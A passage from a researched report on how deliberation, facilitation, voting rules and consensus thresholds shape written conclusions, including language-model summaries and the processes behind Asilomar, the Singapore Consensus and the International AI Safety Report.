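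You can't detect a biased moderator from fairness ratings, though. Most of the Yale students liked the process and recommended it for future classes, and none objected, even though more than half had heard a moderator argue for one side on the first question.

A larger experiment replaced some of the human moderators with software. In November 2023, Grönlund, Herne and colleagues held a citizens' parliament on four proposals about drugs and fuel taxes with 671 randomly selected Finns (*Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, 2024). They assigned 200 people by lot to meet in person with a human moderator, 234 to meet online with a human moderator and 237 to meet online with an automated one. Each group had about ten members, and the same human moderators worked in person and online.

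Human moderators were supposed to step in only if the conversation dried up or if someone dominated, stayed silent or was disrespectful. Moderation software did the same job. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform of this type, which queues speakers, nudges participants and manages the agenda.

Grönlund and Herne, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, compared groups that met in person, online with a human moderator, and online with an automated moderator. Opinions moved considerably. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support for legalising cannabis rose from 4.1 to 5.3, and support for abolishing a tax on diesel vehicles fell from 6.1 to 4.9. The size of the shifts differed slightly between the three settings, but Grönlund and Herne concluded that the mode of moderation did not affect the outcome. In person, 95 per cent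 of participants were very or fairly satisfied, compared with 93 per cent online with a human moderator and 83 per cent with the automated one. The human-moderated online groups met on Zoom and the automated ones on a different platform, so automated moderation may not fully explain the lower satisfaction.

This is good evidence that a facilitator who only manages turns can be automated without changing what people conclude. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that automation is also much cheaper. However, the Finnish experiment had no unmoderated groups and no biased moderators, so it can't show how much either would matter. It also didn't test AI facilitators that steer content, such as the one in *Beyond Moderation*, which writes consensus statements for participants to vote on between rounds.

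### One script in every room

Organisers who worry about the influence of individual facilitators usually write a facilitation guide. The Finnish organisers trained their moderators in four sessions and gave them detailed written instructions, to make the groups' experiences as similar as possible. Nesta used one guide for all 36 of its workshops on AI in public services.

A shared guide makes facilitators more alike. Twelve people moderated the Yale groups, and Spada and Vreeland found no differences between them, probably because all twelve read from scripts. Yet those scripts moved votes by up to 20 points. The researchers could detect this only because they had written several versions and assigned them at random. If all 24 groups had heard the case for the long paper, comparing them would not have revealed the steering.

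The reason is simple arithmetic. A room's result can be broken down like this:

room's result = participants' own view + guide's slant + facilitator's influence + chance

If two groups use the same guide, comparing their results won't reveal its slant, because the slant affects both. Averaging the results of more groups that use the guide won't remove the slant either.

Suppose half the guests at each of the institute's four tables would support licensing if nobody steered them. In one version of the workshop, each facilitator improvises and steers their table in a different direction. In the other, all four follow a guide that raises support for licensing by 20 percentage points.

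| Table | Support with improvising facilitators | Support with a shared, slanted guide |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 71% |
| B | 35% | 69% |
| C | 60% | 70% |
| D | 40% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 70% |

The improvising facilitators' results look unreliable, but their average is right. The facilitators who share a guide get four results that nearly match and are all about 20 points too high. A report could describe these as four tables independently reaching the same conclusion, and most readers would find that persuasive.

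Improvising works this well only because the invented facilitators' leanings cancel out. If all four work for the institute and share its views, the average will be wrong even without a guide. A guide also has the advantage that outsiders can read it and object to it, which they cannot do with a facilitator's tone of voice.

A facilitator's guide can slant a discussion without stating any opinions. A prompt such as "What could go wrong if governments wait?" invites arguments for acting now, and a timetable that gives one side more time can have a similar effect. The guide's writer may see both as process decisions.

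To find out whether a guide matters, organisers need to vary it. The institute could write two guides, perhaps one beginning with the dangers of AI agents and one with their benefits, and assign each to two tables at random. If the tables' ratings differ widely between guides, the conclusion depends on the guide. With only four tables, this test could detect only a very large effect. It also would not show which guide is closer to neutral, because both might be biased in the same direction. Asking one supporter and one opponent of regulation to mark the prompts they consider loaded would take less work and might catch the worst of them.

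### Are experts harder to move?

None of these studies tested experts, so they can't show whether experts resist facilitators better than students or members of the public do.

There are reasons to expect experts to be harder to move than the Yale students were. Psychologists have found that motivated people who understand a subject are harder to persuade, and in Field's survey about AI risk, reading a short passage barely changed respondents' opinions. But the Yale students also understood their options and cared about their workload, and mild arguments from a graduate student still seem to have moved some of them. Their youth may not explain this, since research is divided on whether young people change their minds more easily.

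Facilitators of expert workshops also have more authority than the Yale moderators, who had no experience of designing courses and no power over grades. In a laboratory experiment that built on the Yale design, Park (2012) found that moderators had more influence when participants thought them more expert. If organisers of an AI workshop choose a respected researcher as facilitator because the guests will listen, that person may therefore also influence the guests' views more.

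Medical panels do not supply the missing evidence on facilitators. The English clinicians in Raine's experiment followed a written protocol, but every group that met used the same one, so the experiment could not measure the protocol's effect.

Spada and Vreeland recommend some precautions that would suit experts too. Organisers can warn participants that moderators may influence them, since people who expect persuasion tend to resist it. Organisers can also ask facilitators for their views beforehand, pair facilitators who disagree, and assign them to groups at random. If the institute also collected private ratings before and after each discussion, it could check whether participants' views move towards their facilitator's. One workshop with four tables would provide very little evidence, but ten workshops would provide 40 tables of experts.

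## What is lost or added when a discussion becomes a written conclusion?

When the institute's guests go home, its staff have notes from four tables, a spreadsheet of ratings and a few weeks to write a report. If each table talked for six hours at about 150 words a minute, the four tables produced about 216,000 words. A 20-page report holds about 10,000, so the staff must leave out more than 95 per cent of the words. They also add things nobody said, such as headings, an order of importance and sentences that connect one guest's point to another's.

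To turn notes into a report, the staff select remarks, group them into themes, word the conclusions, count who agrees and ask the participants to sign off. Any of these steps can change a conclusion, even if everyone acts in good faith.

### From notes to recommendations

Note-takers make the first selection, here as in RAND's exercises on AI crises, because a remark they miss cannot appear in the report. The way staff group the remarks can then change the order of priorities. Suppose nine of the 24 guests worry most about losing control of AI agents, six about theft of models, five about insiders at AI companies and four about insecure chips. Loss of control ranks first, but if the staff merge the other three topics under "security", that theme has 15 supporters and ranks first instead. Either grouping is defensible, and readers see only the one the staff chose.

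Organisers often do not explain how they turned a discussion into a written conclusion. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 Delphi studies. Most combined rating scales with open questions, but 62 per cent did not report how they had analysed the open answers.

Wording can hide disagreement among people who vote the same way. Atkins, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The process of developing evidence-based guidance in medicine and public health*, interviewed 39 members of three groups that wrote guidance for NICE, the body that advises England's health service. Members said in 24 comments that a recommendation should be something the service could do at once, and in 22 others that it should be an aspiration that pushes the service to change. Two members could therefore approve the same sentence and want different things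 from it. Similarly, workshop participants who agree that "governments should license developers of advanced agents" may disagree about whether that means this year or eventually.

The NICE members also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Some accepted little besides randomised trials, while others included the experience of doctors and patients. One complained that the group dismissed studies as insufficiently rigorous, "yet we were all allowed to pontificate".

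A panel's reasons can change while it works. *Reaching beyond the review of research evidence* (Richter Sundberg, Garvare and Nyström, 2017) followed 25 Swedish health professionals as they ranked about 230 pairings of a health problem with a treatment, such as counselling for heavy drinkers. The researchers observed 104 hours of meetings. The official method required the panel to weigh research evidence, severity, cost-effectiveness and ethics. Members agreed quickly when the evidence was clear, but when it was weak and the need was great, they took much longer and added criteria of their own, including the needs of vulnerable groups.

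The panel found that studies of small groups, such as pregnant women with a particular problem, tended to earn low grades for evidence, so it decided to raise recommendations for vulnerable groups by one step automatically. The published guideline described this criterion as "increased severity of medical conditions due to certain circumstances". A reader would probably take that for a medical finding, although it came from a debate about fairness. The panel also reopened some settled decisions after officials noticed conflicts with other decisions, so the final ranking is more consistent than the discussions were.

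Workshop participants sometimes reject a conclusion drafted before they meet. *The “Child Health Evidence Week” and GRADE grid may aid transparency* (Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues, 2012) describes a five-day workshop in Kenya where 70 people, mostly health workers, settled 11 questions about hospital care for children. A core team of 14 had drafted a recommendation on each. One draft recommended replacing injected penicillin with oral amoxicillin for severe pneumonia. Evidence of moderate quality suggested that the two worked equally well, and amoxicillin was cheaper and easier to give. The panel voted against the change, probably because the evidence came from settings or patients unlike their own.

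The participants voted anonymously and had treated many children with pneumonia. Both probably made it easier for them to reject a draft than it would be for AI experts, who seldom have comparable cases to draw on.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Even the seemingly mechanical step of counting votes can leave a group with statements that contradict each other, although each member's votes are consistent. Suppose three experts agree that a company should delay a model's release if, and only if, the model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate.

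| | The model has a dangerous capability | The safeguards are inadequate | So delay release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three experts accept each premise, but two of the three reject the conclusion that follows from both. A report writer could deduce from the majority view on each premise that the experts favour delay, or report from the vote on the conclusion that they oppose it, and either account would be accurate.

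The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that changing the voting rule can't fully solve this. When statements are linked like the three in the table, no method can guarantee complete and consistent group answers if it must also work for any consistent opinions the members hold, give every member equal weight, and decide every statement by the same rule, using only members' opinions on that statement.

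Every group must therefore give something up. If it votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion, it treats some statements differently from others, and may endorse a conclusion that most members reject. If it votes only on the conclusion, it can't give its reasons. If it lets the chair decide, members no longer have equal weight.

Contradictions like this arise only when opinions are split in a particular way. If three experts each picked one of the four possible combinations of premises at random, 6 of the 64 outcomes, or about 9 per cent, would contain a contradiction. Real experts don't answer at random, and nobody knows how often these contradictions occur in workshops.

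A consensus threshold above two-thirds prevents an outright contradiction. If more than two-thirds accept each premise, less than a third reject each one, so those who reject at least one premise make up less than two-thirds, which is too few to pass "do not delay". But the group may still say nothing about the conclusion. If 17 of the institute's 24 guests accept that the model has a dangerous capability, and 17 accept that the safeguards are inadequate, both statements pass a 70 per cent threshold, but as few as 10 guests may accept both. The report could then list both premises as agreed and leave out delay, which only those 10 support. Most readers would draw the conclusion anyway and attribute it to the group.

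Organisers can avoid misleading readers by holding votes on both the premises and the conclusion and publishing all the results. They can also publish how many people accepted every step of the argument.

### What counts as agreement

Many organisers never define consensus. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009, of which 98 claimed to assess consensus. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, about 26 per cent of the studies in that review gave no definition. Definitions also vary. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which compares several reviews, reports that one found 11 statistical definitions and another found cut-offs from 20 to 100 per cent. The organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI required 90 per cent agreement.

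Whether a panel is found to have agreed on anything can depend on how consensus is defined. *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining* (Grant, Booth and Khodyakov, 2018) compared five common types of consensus measure. According to RAND's guidance on Delphi panels, the results ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none.

Suppose ten experts rate a statement 1, 1, 1, 2, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 9 on a nine-point scale. One common rule defines consensus as a median of at least 7, and the median here is exactly 7. Another common rule requires 75 per cent of the panel to give a rating of 7 or more, but only 60 per cent do. Under the first rule, the panel has reached consensus even though four of its ten members strongly reject the statement.

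*Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies* (Lange, Kopkow and colleagues, 2020) tested rating scales and thresholds on 87 German patients awaiting knee replacements. Each patient rated the same 19 treatment goals, such as less pain or climbing stairs, on three different scales. The table shows how many goals passed in the first survey.

| Share of patients who must rate it a main goal | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
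|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| More than 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| More than 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

In Lange and colleagues' study, the nine-point scale produced the most consensus, although RAND warns in its guidance that fewer response options make consensus more likely. The result probably reflects how much of each scale counted as a yes, which was the top third of the three-point and nine-point scales (7, 8 and 9 on the nine-point scale) but only the top fifth of the five-point scale. When the same patients answered again within two weeks, the number of goals that passed a 70 per cent threshold on the five-point scale rose from 9 to 13.

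The participants were patients describing what they wanted, and experts judging facts may answer more consistently. But the threshold's effect is arithmetic, so it would apply to any panel with many ratings close to the threshold.

No agreement threshold is correct for every purpose. Logullo and colleagues suggest that rules for preventing infection in surgery may need strong agreement because mistakes would be severe, while research priorities may need less. That reasoning is harder to apply to warnings, because a strict threshold favours whatever would happen if the panel made no statement. A 90 per cent threshold keeps doubtful safeguards out of a report, but it also excludes a warning of possible catastrophic failure that 80 per cent of the experts support.

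Knowing how many others agree can also change people's ratings. According to Schifano and Niederberger, Barrios and colleagues found that participants were more likely to move towards the group's view if more than 75 per cent already agreed with it. RAND advises organisers to choose their measure of consensus and the number of rounds before they collect any ratings. Organisers who keep asking until people agree may get agreement that hides real differences. RAND also suggests printing anonymous quotations from people who disagree.

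### Who stands behind the text

Readers cannot tell from the threshold who is responsible for the final wording. The US National Academies, which advise the country on science, engineering and medicine, deal with this by publishing different kinds of documents under different rules.

| | Consensus study report | Workshop proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Findings, conclusions and recommendations, typically | An account of presentations and discussions |
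| Writer | A committee of experts | A rapporteur, who writes up the event |
| Whose view it represents | The National Academies' | That of each person quoted |

Proceedings belong in the second column even when the subject is important and the speakers are eminent. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) recounts four workshop sessions from June and July 2024. A National Academies staff member wrote it. Neither the other participants nor the planning committee endorses the opinions in it. Three outside reviewers commented on a draft but did not endorse the contents or see the final version.

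A policymaker who takes a suggestion from these proceedings and writes "the National Academies recommend" is therefore wrong, though the cover makes the mistake easy. The mistake matters because the sessions were meant to find approaches for more detailed guidance, and the workshop's funder, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes a framework for managing AI risk. An idea could pass from one speaker into official guidance without any group having agreed to it.

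Proceedings still involve choices. A planning committee of 12, including people from Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, chose the three main topics, and the rapporteur decided how much space each remark received. But proceedings can keep an unpopular view that a committee writing a consensus report would negotiate away. They are more useful for learning what ideas exist, though a consensus report better shows what a group will defend.

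Sign-off on a whole document can also hide disagreement. Suppose the institute's report contains six recommendations, each supported by 20 of the 24 guests, so all six pass an 80 per cent threshold. If the four opponents are different people each time, every guest opposes one recommendation, and nobody agrees with the whole report even though it describes each vote accurately. The institute should therefore also publish how each guest voted, without names.

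### When agreement leaves out the worst case

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has government delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which is an unusually strict form of sign-off. Its 2007 assessment projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out the possibility that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would start to flow into the sea much faster, because the models of the time could not represent it well.

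*The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* in 2007 by Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then fix on the numbers. Extreme possibilities drop out because experts can't agree on them, even if they would do the most damage. The IPCC's 2001 assessment had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres for sea-level rise, and the top figure in its 2007 assessment was lower. The two ranges treated uncertainty differently, but somebody comparing only the top figures could think that the danger had shrunk. The paper called for the IPCC to report the range of its authors' views and say where they had disagreed.

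Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the working group behind the assessment, and several of its authors defended it in the same journal in 2008. They had a good case. The summary stated that the range excluded faster ice flow, that larger rises were possible, and that scientists understood the process too poorly to give an upper bound. It also included an illustration in which faster flow added 10 to 20 centimetres to the top of the range. Nobody knew enough to justify giving a probability.

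The two sides mostly disagree about what a written conclusion has to achieve. The 2007 report accurately reflected what its authors knew, and a careful reader could find the warning, but a headline has room only for "18 to 59 centimetres". In its 2021 summary, the IPCC put a number on the extreme case without claiming agreement about its probability. It said, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

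The same difficulty is worse for reports on AI risk, because climate scientists can at least measure ice sheets. If a workshop publishes only what 80 per cent of its experts accept, its report will tend to contain familiar harms such as fraud and biased decisions. It may leave out loss of control because a third of the experts think it far-fetched, and readers may take the omission as reassurance. The institute could follow the IPCC's later practice and list serious possibilities that did not reach the threshold, with the number of experts who took each one seriously. Some would be false alarms, so the list should also include the sceptics' reasons.

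### Summaries written by language models

Organisers increasingly use language models to turn notes into text. A model can read all 216,000 words from the institute's tables, which tired staff may not do, but it also chooses what to include, how to group it and how to word it, as staff do.

The best-known experiments are in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind. British participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. In the team's system, the Habermas Machine, one model drafted several possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and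 the revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms. According to *Agora* (2026), participants often rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and more impartial.

A preference of 56 per cent is modest, but it is remarkable that the machine matched human mediators in 2024. It is less clear whether people should want such a statement as the record of a discussion. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that the experiments measured how highly participants ranked the statements. A high ranking could mean that members had reconciled their views, or that the machine had found wording nobody minded.

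*Habermolt* (2026) offers some evidence for the second possibility. It describes a system in which AI agents discuss questions on behalf of their users, and it compares ten ways of combining the agents' views into one statement. Statements that were closer to every agent's view tended to be less useful to somebody drafting a policy. A text that stays close to what everyone already shares tends to become generic. The comparison covered only ten discussions, and language models did the scoring, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

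*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whether language models' summaries drop minority views. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States on ten questions, had models summarise them, and asked 4,500 other people to rate some of the summaries. They used the ratings to train a small judge model, which scored summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1.

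For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. All 18 models represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, while the best and worst models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores. When the researchers picked the group at random instead, the gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.002.

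They also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a claim that tariffs help people talk about race. The models represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two kinds of minority barely overlapped. People who felt alone in their opinion often wrote something common but hesitant, while people with unusual reasons often didn't know their reasons were unusual. Asking "does anyone disagree?" in a workshop would probably miss the second group.

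The direction of this result is convincing because it holds for both definitions and disappears in the random comparison. The size is harder to interpret. The judge model's scores correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.48, although the next best model's correlated at about 0.20. Some gap is also appropriate, because a fair summary gives more room to common views. Above all, the study included no summaries written by people, so we can't tell from it whether a human rapporteur would have done better. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

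The study's own findings became less accurate when they were summarized. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), apparently citing the study, says that models' summaries are also sensitive to the order in which they receive the opinions. The study's introduction does mention "order bias", but its results section reports no meaningful effect of order. Someone who read only the introduction, or only the later paper, would believe something the data do not support.

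If organisers use models to replay or extend a discussion as well as summarise it, the simulated panel would be a poor check on whether the real panel's consensus was genuine. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of models agree more than the people they imitate.

A model can also reword dissent during the discussion. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways of helping junior members of a group who disagreed with their seniors. When the AI posted its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. When it also posted paraphrases of their private messages, they wrote more but felt less safe and less influential. Interviews suggested that seniors often discounted messages from the AI, and that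 juniors no longer felt the points were theirs. Staff who paraphrase an objection for a report could have the same effect. The two guests who objected throughout the institute's workshop would probably be better served by each writing their own paragraph.

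## How were the main AI safety consensus documents made?

Politicians and journalists who write that AI experts agree about safety often rely on one of a few documents. The organisers used procedures ranging from a vote on every line to no vote, and some of the same people helped make several of the documents.

### Asilomar: 90 per cent support for every principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought leaders from academia and industry to a conference at Asilomar in California. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the aim was to find out whether the field shared a vision for AI and, if so, what it was.

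The Asilomar conference organisers collected views from published reports on the opportunities and threats of AI. They condensed these into a list of principles by looking for overlap, asked attendees for changes and additions before the conference, and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added several, improved others and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees which versions they supported, and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

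The participants had real influence over the text, and the rule for keeping a principle was strict and public. But the institute's account does not list the rejected principles, so readers can't see what the participants disagreed about.

The threshold also applied to each principle, not to the whole list. If every principle had barely passed and objections to different principles had been unrelated, about 9 per cent of participants (0.9²³) would have accepted all 23. The real share was probably much higher, because some principles must have been almost uncontroversial and people who object to one principle often object to related ones.

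Researchers who signed the list could still disagree about what it meant. Under the Capability Caution principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle but said it bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he saw as a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible, and to prepare for that. Both men would count as supporters in a survey that recorded only whether people support the principle.

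Years after the Asilomar vote, following the launch of ChatGPT, the California State Assembly considered a measure to endorse the 23 principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. Legislators can adopt the principles because they agree with them, but the vote gives them little extra reason to, since the voters were guests of one institute and most of the systems that now worry legislators did not yet exist.

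### One sentence and many signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field.

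People could either sign the sentence as written or not sign it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign alongside someone who put it at 50 per cent, and a supporter of strict licensing alongside someone who only wanted more research. The signatures are good evidence that many leading researchers and executives took the risk seriously in 2023, but not of how likely the signatories thought extinction was or what they wanted governments to do.

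In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology and use it to gain power and wealth. A signed statement has no place for such an objection, so Narayanan could only decline to sign. The published list doesn't show whether someone declined or had never heard of the statement.

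In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more specific statement, 30 words long, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the three company heads were not among the signatories at its launch. Signing it meant supporting a ban on something their companies were trying to build, rather than naming a priority as they had in 2023. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was still too vague to turn into policy.

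Unlike a list of signatures, a survey also counts the people who disagree. In Field's survey of AI experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time. The survey also found some agreement on topics that no statement had covered. For example, 57 per cent agreed that future AI systems may deserve moral consideration, with similar support among safety researchers, academics and industry staff. The percentages are rough because few of the people Field wrote to responded.

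### Singapore: a committee draft and a hundred reviewers

In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Singapore's government held a conference on AI safety in April and published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in May (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*).

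According to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight academics wrote a consultation draft before the conference. They based it on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. They then sent the draft to all the participants, more than 100 people from 11 countries, who commented in writing and in person. The text went through several rounds of changes. The document sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

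The second conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), the new edition began as an update of the 2025 text and went to a steering committee and all participants for comments. The committee had 14 members, including all eight from the year before.

The main structural change was a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that safeguards do not prevent. The 2025 edition had covered this in a short section of its control area. The new edition combines it with monitoring of AI systems across the economy, incident response, and shared infrastructure for AI agents. It says the change was made because growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is not enough. A companion report adds ten principles for managing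 AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires.

Some preparation also took place outside the conference. *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, by Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, advertised a workshop where small groups would identify what the next edition should emphasise. The government agency behind the conference supported the workshop. The hosts approved each registration, 38 people signed up, and participants did not need to know the first edition. The 2026 report does not mention this workshop in its description of the process, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contributed to the fourth area.

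Neither edition's description of its process mentions a vote, a consensus threshold or a way to record dissent, so it is hard to tell what "consensus" means. At Asilomar a principle needed people to support it, whereas a paragraph stayed in the Singapore draft unless someone objected strongly enough to get it removed. Someone who reads a long draft and comments only on the three topics they know best has not endorsed the rest.

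The conclusion of the 2026 edition is more modest than its title. It reports a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledges that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research. In other words, they broadly agreed that the listed topics matter, but not on which matter most. A government could reasonably use the document to check whether its research programme has left out a subject that specialists consider important, but not to decide how to divide a fixed budget between, say, tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for tracing AI-generated images.

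IMDA, the Singapore agency that helped to organise the conferences, calls the 2025 document a shared global understanding of the highest-priority research problems. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA representatives write that it reflects the shared priorities of over 100 experts. The experts commented on the text, but nobody has published how many of them hold those priorities.

The Singapore organisers also expected to find agreement. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives its aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" on important areas of research. The Asilomar organisers had, at least on paper, left open the possibility that there was no consensus. A committee that sets out to demonstrate agreement has a reason to leave out whatever might undermine it, though this does not make the Singapore text wrong.

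### The International AI Safety Report: the chair decides

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. The British government commissioned it after hosting the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and asked Bengio to chair it.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report.

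If panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. The panel then sees a nearly final version, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules also require the writers to say where experts in the field agree, and to explain where and why they don't. The UK government wrote these rules for the first report. But its notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025 while the second report was in preparation, still presents them as the way the series works.

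Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they made the latest edition of the Report. More than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society read a combined draft. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose products the Report assesses. The writers considered all the comments but decided for themselves which to act on.

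The Report is a summary of the evidence by a named group, with one person responsible for the result. It therefore doesn't express the agreement of the 30 or so governments that nominated panel members, although people often describe it that way. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of those governments, of any individual writer or adviser, or even of the chair. It also makes no policy recommendations. It is a good source for what research had shown by early 2026 but a poor one for what governments have accepted.

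A single decision-maker can keep a text clear where a committee might compromise on vague wording, but the chair's own views could steer the conclusions. Bengio has publicly signed statements about extinction and superintelligence. His choice of contributors reduces this risk. Narayanan, who criticised the extinction statement, is a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote a sceptical book on AI with Narayanan, is in the writing group. Neither can veto anything, but they would probably have objected to a one-sided draft.

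The chair also decides the scope, after consultation. The 2026 edition focuses on risks from the most advanced systems and drops several subjects from the 2025 edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The Report explains the narrower scope, but someone who reads only the chapter list could conclude that experts no longer worry about them.

Governments that dislike the Report can withhold their support instead of objecting in a footnote. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, and the Report does not contain an American objection. The United States is also absent from the list of countries that nominated panel members, which includes China.

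A long review also makes a text go out of date sooner. The Report, published in February 2026, says that AI agents can reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. By the end of that year, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Giving governments a vote

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a different division of power for a new United Nations panel. An advisory council could change the wording of a report if two-thirds of its members agreed. The council would try to approve the final text by consensus or, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote. The proposal also provided for notes of dissent.

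Under a two-thirds rule, 20 members of a 30-member council could rewrite a sentence over the objections of the other ten and of the scientists who drafted it. The initiative proposed this arrangement mainly to win political support, since governments are more likely to act on a text they helped write. It also argued that AI raises questions beyond the scope of an ordinary scientific panel. Under the rules of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio could refuse such a rewrite. The IPCC's line-by-line approval gives each government more power to block a sentence than a two-thirds rule would.

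The UN later created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Its first report, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), claims a "broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) included a similar sentence in a paper on the future of the International AI Safety Report. That paper drew on a workshop and had many authors.

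Such sentences are honest and let people with reservations take part. But they also let members distance themselves from any finding that proves embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which findings were disputed.

The table compares how organisers produced the documents. It also includes *AI Security Priorities*, by RAND and Irregular, because its participants gave private ratings.

| Document | Who chose the participants | Who wrote the first draft | Decision rule | Record of dissent |
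|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Future of Life Institute | The institute, from published reports | 90% support for each principle | No failed principles or objections in the institute's account |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Signatories decided for themselves | Center for AI Safety | Sign or decline | None |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Signatories decided for themselves | Future of Life Institute | Sign or decline | None |
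| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Singapore's government, as host | Eight academics, from existing agendas | Revision after comments, with no vote described | None described |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Singapore's government, as host | Writers updating the 2025 text | Revision after comments, with no vote described | A general remark that contributors differ on how to prioritise |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | The chair chose writers and advisers, and governments nominated the panel | The writing team | The chair decides | Panel members may add a footnote or an appendix |
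| *AI Security Priorities*, 2026 | RAND and Irregular | Researchers, from five interviews | Average of private ratings | Spread of ratings for each leading project |

### Two lists of priorities

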